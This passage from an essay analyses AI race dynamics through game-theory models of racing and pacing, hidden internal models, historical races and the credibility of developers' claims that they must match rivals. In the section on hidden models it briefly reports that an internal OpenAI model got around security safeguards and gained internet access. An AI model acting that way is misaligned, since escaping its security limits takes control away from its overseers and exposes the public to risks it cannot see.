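In the paper's example of a small lead, the leader is at the threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival has 0.1. If the rival always races, racing is worth 0.3448 to the leader. If the leader paces instead, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again from a level position, and pacing first is worth only 0.3396 in total. In that case the leader would have done better to race from the start, because it gave up its lead for a short period of safety.

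If the rival paces once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth 0.3699. The leader's first move is identical in both cases, so whether it benefits the leader depends on what the rival does later.

A leader that says "we must race because they will" is right if its rival would race no matter what. It is also right if the rival races only because it expects the leader to, but then the two firms are keeping each other in a race that neither wants. As in the simpler games, outsiders can't tell these cases apart.

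In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one developer makes a convincing commitment to caution, its rivals slow down too, but in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, rivals may or may not slow down.

A leader can slow down first to find out whether its rival will pace. In the example, if the rival doesn't return the slowdown, the leader loses about 0.005, or 1.5% of what racing is worth. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace after catching up. The loss grows with the size of the lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead needs to be 48% sure, and one that is more than 0.29 ahead is worse off slowing down immediately even if the rival is certain to pace. Such a leader earns about 2.4 times as much as its rival and would lose too much of that advantage while waiting for the rival to catch up.

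In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a different bargain for states. The laggard stays out of one dangerous kind of technology, and in exchange the leader shares other discoveries, without having to let the laggard catch up. They too find that the size of the gap matters. When being ahead is very valuable, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is within a certain range.

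Restraint also gets harder if firms start late. Two firms that are level with each other and have already passed the threshold must pause and wait for safety before they can pace. With a constant hazard of 0.9, they would rather race on than wait once they are more than 0.06 units above the threshold, a distance they cover in an eighth of a time unit. If the hazard keeps rising with distance, as it does in the paper's own version of the example, they would still choose to wait at up to roughly ten times that distance, because racing on becomes more dangerous the further they go. How late firms can start therefore depends on how the hazard changes with distance, which nobody has measured for AI.

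The theory doesn't predict whether firms in the middle range will race or pace. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han has a similar range, although its risk falls only on the player who takes it. If players had to choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole game, both all-Safe and all-Unsafe would be equilibria at any maximum risk between about 51% and 92%. The 60% and 90% versions both fall in this range, which may partly explain why people played them alike. Participants who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, which would be expected if early moves shape what players expect of each other. That link was only marginally significant in the fullest statistical model.

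### The threat that holds pacing together

In the pacing equilibrium described so far, a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, and then both firms pace again, provided that they aren't too far above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also study a harsher rule, called a grim trigger, in which both firms pace until either departs from the pacing path, after which both race forever.

A threat to race forever is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, even though racing hurts the firm that carries out the threat. Racing is then the best reply to a rival that races, so each firm will race if it expects the other to. This is also the strongest credible threat, because no equilibrium gives either firm less than mutual racing does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under the same hazard condition, permanent pacing is possible if and only if it is worth at least as much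 to each firm as mutual racing at every level of capability. The proof covers many profit functions besides the exponential one. In the example, permanent pacing is worth 0.400 and mutual racing is worth 0.345.

The grim trigger is vulnerable to renegotiation, which the equilibrium conditions don't rule out. After a breach, both firms would still earn more by going back to pacing, so they would have good reason to agree to start again. A firm that expects this has less to fear from breaking the arrangement. The forgiving strategy avoids this problem, but it relies on the rival seeing a breach at once.

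Firms that cooperate don't necessarily cooperate on safety. If profits grow fast enough to outweigh both discounting and risk (*r* plus the hazard is less than *α*), Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in the middle range in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both get more from this than from pacing, although they spend time above the threshold and may cause a disaster. This can't happen with the numbers in the example, where *r* alone is larger than *α*.

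### Hidden AI models and the longest safe lag

Companies build and use AI models internally before they release them. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, for example, Anthropic plans an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities. A rival looking only at released products could not tell whether Anthropic was observing the wait.

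Fudenberg and Koh add such secrecy through a fixed deployment lag, *L*, before a model becomes visible, profitable and risky. Suppose that both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. Its rival notices nothing until the first faster model comes out, and by then the secret racer leads by (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can race from then on, but it can no longer close the gap.

The longest lag at which pacing survives, *L*\*, is the one that makes breaking away worth exactly as much as pacing. For the example it takes four steps, again with a constant hazard of 0.9. (The result needs a hazard that stays below the upper cutoff, and in the paper's version of the example the hazard rises without limit.)

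1. **Value of pacing.** This is *P*(0) = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4.
2. **Before the rival responds.** Count time from the release of the first faster model, since profits before then are already fixed. The secret racer's expected discounted profit shrinks at a rate of 3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.4, made up of discounting, its own progress, the pacing rival's progress and the hazard. This period is worth [1 − exp(−2.4*L*)]/2.4.
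3. **After the rival responds.** The rival's progress now costs the racer 1 instead of 0.5, so the rate rises to 2.9. The remaining profits are worth exp(−2.4*L*)/2.9.
4. **Equality.** Adding the two periods gives the value of breaking away, *B*(*L*). Setting *B*(*L*\*) = 0.4 gives exp(−2.4*L*\*) = 0.232, so *L*\* is about 0.61.

Breaking away is worth 0.345 with no lag, the same as mutual racing. A lag of 1 raises its value to 0.410, and pacing collapses. At a lag of 0.61, the secret racer leads by about 0.3, which keeps its profit 36% higher than if the firms were level.

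The answer is very sensitive to the hazard:

| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

These lags have no fixed length in months. In the example, mutual racing multiplies each firm's profit by 2.7 per unit of time. If profits grew tenfold a year, as Anthropic says its revenue did, a unit would last about five months and the longest lag would be about three months. But the discount rate would then make a dollar due in a year worth a tenth of a cent today. With a more ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, a unit would last 30 years and the longest lag 18 years. The example shows how secrecy undermines restraint, but a regulator can't use it to decide how much secrecy to allow.

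Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to embedded evaluators. This helps in the middle range, but below the lower cutoff, firms won't slow down together no matter how much of each other's progress they can see.

At a hazard of 1.0 or more, pacing remains an equilibrium at any lag, because racing ahead is too dangerous to be worthwhile even against a rival that never responds. When models are hidden, mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, in the weaker sense that neither firm gains by changing its plan at the start. If two firms are level and one slows down, the other still sets the frontier, so the risk is the same and the slower firm earns less. Two firms racing side by side could therefore have no reason to slow down first, even if both saw that the danger was extreme.

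The paper treats hidden models as harmless until release, which is doubtful. Business Standard reported that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained internet access. If secret development is itself dangerous, breaking away is less attractive than the calculation suggests, but the public also faces a risk it can't see.

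### How the results depend on the assumptions

Both firms in the paper know exactly where the safety threshold is, but real companies have to judge it for themselves. Anthropic delayed its next flagship model because it wanted the model to meet a higher safety standard than it could at the time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January. A less cautious rival could believe it was pacing itself while training at a rate Anthropic considers racing. Under a grim trigger, one such disagreement would end restraint for good, so real companies would need a more forgiving rule and probably a common way to measure safety.

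In the paper's model, the threshold also rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. During the delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and is moving more than 100 other employees, UA.News reports. If slowing down frees people for safety work, pacing is easier to sustain than in the model. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example would lower the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8, and at a constant hazard of 0.9, racing in every situation would no longer be an equilibrium. But a higher threshold protects both firms, so each may leave the expensive research to the other.

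The argument for pacing depends heavily on the assumption that a disaster ends both firms' profits, because this makes each firm's survival valuable to the other. A smaller disaster might instead ruin the company that caused it and send its customers to the competitor. A firm that expects this has less reason to hold back to keep its rival from racing. Fudenberg and Koh leave out concern for people outside the two firms, and they note that such concern would make pacing easier.

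With more than two firms, slowing down together works only if every firm near the front takes part. The leader in the example slows down, lets its rival catch up and relies on it to pace from then on. If a third firm races past them both, it sets the frontier and the level of risk, and the other two can no longer make anyone safer by pacing. Makers of open models, only about four months behind, could do this soon after the leaders slowed down.

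Finally, firms in the paper can go from a pause to full speed instantly, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* Fudenberg and Koh make stopping irreversible. Real companies are somewhere in between, since they can restart but must first reassign staff and prepare a training run. A company thinking about breaking away would benefit as much from the time its rival needs to restart as from the time the rival needs to notice, so both count towards the lag. The smaller-scale research Anthropic is continuing during its delay should help it restart quickly, but it also means that a rival can't tell from the delay alone how much Anthropic has slowed down.

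## What developers can know about a rival's sudden advance

A developer that says it must match a rival needs some idea of how far ahead the rival is. It can test the rival's released models and compare their benchmark scores and prices. It can also see whom the rival hires and where the rival is building data centres, and the data centres give a rough idea of how much computing power the rival will have in a year or two. Leaks provide some information too, and much of what the public knows about the episodes below comes from internal memos that reached journalists.

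A developer can't see models that a rival has finished but not released, or how much of the rival's research those models now do. It rarely hears about the rival's failed training runs, so the rival's progress looks smoother from outside than it was.

### Models that outsiders can't test

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Redwood Research thinks such gaps have shrunk because companies now compete harder and release models soon after training and testing them. If so, employees learn about new capabilities only slightly earlier than everyone else.

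According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, every major model spends months inside the company before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI seems to have used GPT-5.5 internally before releasing it, and that Anthropic seems to have done the same with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The gap between internal use and release has probably shrunk but not closed. Fudenberg and Koh represent this gap as a deployment lag in their model, citing a 2026 report by METR, which evaluates frontier models.

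The gap between developers' best internal models and their public ones may widen again. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer on this in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would sell cheaper models distilled from (trained to imitate) a stronger one that they never release. A rival could then test every product on the market and still not know how good the best model was. The need for revenue, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting all work against secrecy.

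Regulators aren't much better placed than rivals to detect a sudden advance. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they can't independently find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how companies use them. Regulators would need some of that information to know what to demand.

### From ChatGPT to Claude Mythos

Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Google could try ChatGPT, but it couldn't see GPT-4, whose main training OpenAI had finished months earlier. Google was therefore reacting to a smaller advance than the one OpenAI had made.

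Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Google responded by reassigning teams from research, Trust and Safety (the staff who deal with abuse and harmful content) and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May. According to The Decoder, Google wanted generative AI in all its major services with more than a billion users within months and planned more than 20 AI products for 2023. Reassigning Trust and Safety staff may have weakened other safety work or involved people who cared about safety more closely in the launches.

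OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it stayed for 352 days at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from over 50 benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first model to pass it, in February 2024.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its open reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Other developers could download and test R1, but they had less evidence for judging DeepSeek's claims about its low costs. In the unreviewed preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) describes R1 as matching OpenAI's o1 on key benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Nvidia's share price fell sharply. Qi writes that rival laboratories rushed to respond and that the whole market accelerated.

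Release dates only weakly support the idea that R1 made the American laboratories hurry. OpenAI released a small model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but o1 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index until late March, two months after R1's release. OpenAI had announced the larger o3 in December 2024, before R1, and released it in April 2025. R1's effect on spending was also hard to predict, because a cheaper training method lets a developer either spend less or train a much better model for the same money.

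R1 didn't put DeepSeek in the lead. Its May 2025 update scored 142.0 on the index, slightly below o1 and five points below o3. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

In December 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red". Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and it scored 153.4 on the index, three points more than OpenAI's best model. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points represent about eleven weeks of progress. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told staff in a memo that the following week OpenAI would release a new reasoning model that already beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations, but that ChatGPT still needed major improvements.

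OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and it scored 153.8 on the index, ending Google's lead after 23 days. The new difference of 0.3 points was well within the margin of error. A company can't train a frontier model from scratch in 23 days, but it can bring forward a release, shorten testing or move staff. Qi reports that OpenAI took resources from other planned products, and cites unnamed industry sources who said that models were released without much "holding time" and that employees did not get the delays they asked for. If Altman's memo was right, OpenAI may have been behind Google only in what it had released, not in what it had built. Google couldn't have known that when it launched Gemini 3.

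Qi infers from these weeks that one developer's coming release generally makes all the others release too. As evidence, Qi says that xAI's Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out "within six days", though the dates Qi gives run from 12 to 24 November.

Qi's model doesn't support the pattern either. Two firms improve their products over time, and whoever releases first gets the larger share of the market. In the paper's example, the first firm gets 70%. A firm without competitors would release after 2.40 units of time, when quality has reached 91% of its maximum. Competition brings the first release forward to 0.38, when quality is at 32%. Qi concludes that both firms release then, but by the paper's formulas, a firm whose rival releases at 0.38 earns 0.15 by releasing simultaneously and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 and accepting the smaller share. The model therefore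 gives firms a reason to rush to be first, but a firm whose rival has already released does better by waiting.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself and that selected partners were already using it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Rivals couldn't test the model, so they had to rely on what Anthropic and its partners said. Indirect evidence came later, when 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model appeared.

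OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, but it must have started training them well before the announcement, so the release date doesn't show that it was reacting. Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored nearly the same as GPT-5.5 Pro (161.0 and 161.3). Others were catching up in cybersecurity by October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an open model, GLM 5.3, could by then turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. This is easier than what Mythos Preview did, because a fix shows an attacker where the flaw is.

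### How long leads last

Seventeen models reached the top of Epoch AI's index between February 2024 and June 2026, and stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. o1 stayed for 98 days, the longest of any model since GPT-4.

These figures are for individual models, and a company often replaces its own leading model. OpenAI led for seven months, from o3's release in April 2025 until Gemini 3 Pro's in November, although none of its models led for more than 61 days. In early June 2025, its lead over Google was only about one point, or less than a month's progress. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a new leading model. It says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

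Epoch AI estimates that open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, which corresponds to 8 index points. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The frontier usually takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, so the four-month figure may understate the gap. In cyber capabilities, open models are six to seven months behind.

Suppose a rival has just taken the lead and a developer is considering skipping four weeks of tests to respond. If the rival's model would lead for seven weeks, the tests would take up more than half of that time. New models bring in most of the revenue at a company like Anthropic, so the developer has a real incentive to skip the tests, but it stands to lose only a few weeks of sales by running them. An ordinary new release by a rival is therefore a weak reason to accept a higher risk of catastrophe. It is a better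 reason to keep developing the next model, and Epoch AI argues that small leads pressure companies to do so because a fixed level of capability soon stops being an advantage.

Leads have been short while everyone was racing, though, and they would probably last longer if the followers slowed down. The median of seven weeks doesn't measure what a developer would lose by pausing on its own. If it paused for six months while the frontier kept moving at 14 points a year, it would fall 7 points behind, nearly as far as open models are now.

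A lead gained through automated research could also widen. Suppose A and B both advance by 14 points a year on the index and B is three months, or 3.5 points, behind. If A's models then make its research 50% faster and B's pace does not change, A will be 10.5 points ahead after a year, which is nine months of work for B. If A releases only models slightly better than B's, its lead on the index will still look small.

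The seven-week median is therefore little reassurance about this kind of lead, but it isn't evidence that any developer has one either. B could catch up by automating its own research, hiring A's staff or learning from A's products, and followers have so far done well by such means. A developer that cites a rival's research automation as a reason to hurry mostly can't observe that automation.

### When knowing more makes a race safer

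Better information might seem to be the obvious remedy, but Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that it can make a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on how much luck is involved. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology. The states have the same scores as the teams in Armstrong's model, capability minus safety level, but the highest score doesn't always win. State A wins with probability

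exp(*mk*ₐ) / [exp(*mk*ₐ) + exp(*mk*ᵦ)],

where *k*ₐ and *k*ᵦ are the two scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A score that is higher by 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 5 and 98% when it is 20.

If two states know they are equally capable, and each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, each faces a tradeoff in choosing its safety level *s*, the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. Cutting *s* by a tiny amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, where *m* is decisiveness. If a safe win is worth 1, this gain is worth *sm*ε/4. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the half of cases in which the state would have won anyway, a loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = 2/*m*. At a decisiveness of 5, both states choose a safety level of 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. At 20, they choose 0.1 and the risk is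 90%.

If one state is ahead by 0.5 and both know it, the same calculation gives a risk of 47% at a decisiveness of 5 and 59% at 20. In both cases, the risk is lower when the states learn that they are far apart than when they learn that they are level.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, public information can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, races are safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, provided that decisiveness is below about 6. Above that, public information makes races more dangerous. When decisiveness is lower, luck matters more and closely matched states gain less by cutting corners, which reduces the main danger of public information.

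Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety level affect the risk, as it would if both sides ran dangerous tests. Each state then takes less care, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to the other state. This case fits AI developers better than one in which only the winner creates risk, since many of them run powerful models at the same time.

It isn't clear how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers can predict their progress. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries still published their results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily, which makes AI progress look predictable,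 as progress on the bomb was in 1942, but a top score on the index doesn't end the race the way the first bomb might have.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, transparency helps because hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. This is consistent with Emery-Xu and colleagues' findings, because the two models concern different information. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once and learn only how capable the other is, so they can't respond to what the other does next. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can adjust their caution in response to a rival, so they need to know as early as possible when it speeds up. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that information plays a different role when states can make agreements and respond to each other.

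A developer can learn that a rival has paused training without learning how good the rival's best model is, for example if an inspector confirms that the rival has no large training run under way. If the rival instead published scores for an unreleased model, others would learn how good that model was, and perhaps that the race was very close, but not whether the next training run had begun.

Disclosure rules could take this difference into account. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report their internal models' capabilities and uses, along with their safety measures and governance. The framework is meant for both public documents and confidential reports to regulators. Of the four kinds of information, capabilities are the most likely to worsen a close race if rivals read about them.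 A confidential report avoids that risk, but it can't reassure a rival unless the regulator tells the rival something.

### The missile gap

During the Cold War, the United States armed itself against a Soviet lead that didn't exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by then the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

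Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev wanted the Americans to conclude that they had lost the race and give up. They think this might have worked if he could have proved his claim. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind but did not know how far, and they raced.

Fear of the gap can explain why the United States hurried in the late 1950s, but it doesn't fully explain the next four years. Most of the build-up came after 1961, when the country knew it was ahead by ten to one. Programmes that began out of fear may have continued because the money, factories and political support were already there, or the United States may have wanted a large lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a similar case from Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who observed that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

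The space race, by contrast, began with a real achievement that everyone could observe. The Soviet satellite Sputnik showed that the contest was close. President Eisenhower, who had given the American satellite programme a low priority, sped it up, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, on the other hand, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking its rivals into a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases can't also be used to test it.

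Unlike states, companies have customers who try their products, so false claims about a released model are soon exposed. Claims about internal models are harder to check. A company may make them only to impress investors or recruits, but a rival may still respond by ordering more chips or cutting its tests. If the claim later proves false, the rival can restore the tests for its next model, but it may still have to pay for the chips.

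## Whether to believe a developer that says it must match a rival

A developer can exaggerate a rival's progress as well as its own, which is what Khrushchev exaggerated. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats a New Yorker account of how Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

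A developer's claim that it must match a rival can be correct even if the developer has a commercial reason to make it, and a sincere claim can still be mistaken. An outsider therefore has to judge both the argument and the developer.

### Five premises

A matching claim sounds like a single statement, but it depends on five:

1. The rival has the capability in question or soon will.
2. The rival would not stop if the developer did.
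3. Coming second would be worse than the extra risk to everyone from going faster.
4. The developer's own matching would improve the outcome.
5. Nothing cheaper than matching would do.

If an outsider thinks each of the five premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, the whole claim has only a 33% chance of being right.

Chip deliveries, data centres under construction and models that others can test are good evidence of what a rival can do. Official plans are weaker evidence, because a government racing in secret might publish the same plans as one that wasn't racing. China's AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" towards general AI. Money and chips are harder to hide. Transformer reports that the Chinese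 government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and their models trail the American frontier by only seven months on average.

Nobody sees how a rival responds to a pause until someone pauses. A developer's claim that it must match its rival would be stronger if the rival had sped up during an earlier pause or turned down a specific offer. The claim would be weaker if the rival had copied a precaution, as Altman did with outside evaluators. A rival's racing while everyone else races is little evidence for the claim, because a reluctant racer would do the same.

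Whether to believe the developer also depends on which rival it means. Executives often name China, but a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race to AGI is between mostly American companies. A company worried only about Chinese developers could pause for six weeks and use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. If it says it can't spare six weeks, it either suspects a hidden Chinese advance or is worried about an American competitor.

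*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example about states and superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it put China's chance at 5%, it would hold back, although its own system would be no safer.

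Companies that come second normally lose revenue and staff but survive. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, add that AI products have few network effects (advantages that grow with the number of users), so an early leader can't easily keep its customers. A lead that grew through automated research would be more serious. Arbel and Tokson doubt it would last, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Nobody has tested this yet, so a developer can still make some case that it must match a rival.

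A developer that is safer than its rival may still increase the total risk by matching it. Suppose A's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and B's has a 20% chance. If A deploys first and B then decides not to deploy, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If both deploy and the risks are independent, it rises to 28%. If A's effort also makes B hurry, raising B's own risk to 30%, the total is 37%. To support its claim that it must match B, A has to show that it would displace B or make B more careful.

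A's progress may also help B. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later. Anthropic says three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, but those leads depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to copy.

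**Less drastic alternatives.** A developer could stay slightly behind the frontier and compete on applications, protect its models better against theft, push for rules that bind everyone, or propose an agreement to its rival. It could also match the rival's capability without matching its lower safety standard. A developer that has tried some of these and can explain why they failed has a much stronger case that it must match its rival than one that has tried none. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, without waiting for the US government.

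### Cheap talk and how far it should move belief

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much an informed party can convey when it can say anything without penalty and its interests differ from the listener's. Here the informed party is a developer that knows how badly it needs to keep pace with a rival, a need equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The listener is a regulator that wants to give the developer exactly that much freedom, but the developer wants slightly more.

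Suppose the developer wants 0.1 more than it needs. It can't credibly report its exact need, because if the regulator believed the report, the developer would add 0.1 to it. At most, it can convey whether its need is low (below 0.3) or high. The regulator then grants the average need for that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both grants, so it gains nothing by switching messages. If the developer wants at least 0.25 more than it needs, the regulator learns nothing from anything it says.

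A matching claim probably belongs near that extreme. Both a reluctant racer and an eager one, which would race even if its rivals stopped, gain from making the claim, because it may bring lighter regulation, government contracts or more patience from worried employees. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one on using copyrighted material to train AI. OpenAI might believe all of it, but a company that cared only about copyright costs could have written the same submission.

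The effect on an outsider's belief is easy to calculate. Take 100 reluctant and 100 eager racers, and suppose that 95 of the reluctant ones and 90 of the eager ones say they must match their rivals. Of the 185 that make the claim, 95 are reluctant, or 51%. The statement has moved belief by about one percentage point. Now suppose 60 reluctant racers and 10 eager ones make a costly conditional offer, for example to stop a valuable training run if a rival stops too. The figures are invented:

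| What the outsider sees | Share of reluctant racers | Share of eager racers | Belief that the developer is reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| It says it must match a rival | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| It makes a costly conditional offer | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| It makes no such offer | 40% | 90% | 31% |

A sceptic who starts at 20% instead of 50% would move to 60% after seeing the offer that requires a sacrifice. Hearing the bare claim in ten interviews wouldn't change the sceptic's estimate, since both types of developer would repeat it. If offers required so little sacrifice that half of the eager racers also made them, an offer would move an open-minded outsider only from 50% to 55%.

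A promise to slow down can be cheap talk too. In the assurance game from the first section, a developer that intends to race gets 3 if its rival slows and 1 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to expect it to slow down. A player that breaks a public pledge loses credibility, so Katzke and Futerman count such a pledge as a weak commitment device. But a developer that says only that it must match its rivals has made no pledge that it could break.

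### The case for the claim

A developer's claim that it must match a rival is strongest when the rival is less careful and would otherwise lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk depends only on the winner's safety level, so a careful developer that drops out may raise the risk by letting a careless one win.

Altman and Amodei both apply a version of this argument to countries. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), they say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that allied countries scale up quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that US and Chinese goals for the world order are fundamentally at odds. If so, it matters who comes first even if both countries would build safe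 systems. This makes coming second look worse, but it doesn't show whether China is racing or would stop.

Developers also argue that safety work needs frontier models. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable systems, and a team that studies last year's model could miss it or develop a safeguard that no longer works on newer ones. A developer that stopped training would gradually lose the ability to do this research on its own models. But it could still do much of the work a few months behind the frontier, or through access to another company's models. Safety research is therefore a better reason for a developer to have access to models at or near the frontier than to be ahead of its rivals.

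A similar argument is that staying near the front gives a developer influence. Altman might not have matched Amodei's offer on outside evaluators if Anthropic had lacked a leading model. Governments and customers may also copy the practices of a successful company sooner than those of one that has given up. This is a reason to stay near the front, but a developer that relies on it should be able to point to something it has done with its influence. Its place at the frontier hasn't made anyone safer if it uses that influence mainly to oppose rules for itself.

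### The case against the claim

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They consider dangers including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Belief in a race can start one, because each side treats the other's precautions as preparations to race. Arbel and Tokson describe this as a security dilemma created by race talk, in which each new investment is treated as evidence for the next.

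Transformer reported a small example of how this might work. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is only one person's account, relayed by an American researcher. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and want the United States to avoid provoking it into a race.

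The commercial interest is easier to document. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, and the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use national-security language strategically to resist regulation. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* goes further and says the industry adopted such language to avoid constraints and profit from conflict. But motives are hard to prove from outside, and an interested party can be right. Its interest is a reason to give its word little weight and examine the five premises directly.

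Some critics say the rival is exaggerated. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Transformer, calls the idea of a US–China race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". The evidence about Chinese plans and spending supports him on a state-led race to superintelligence. But it doesn't show whether a Chinese company could soon match a particular American model, which is often all that a developer's claim requires. Talk of a race with China also can't fully explain the companies' behaviour, because OpenAI would have had the same reason to declare its code red over Gemini 3 if nobody had mentioned China.

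Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumptions and argue that racing still defeats its purpose. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. They find only three ways out:

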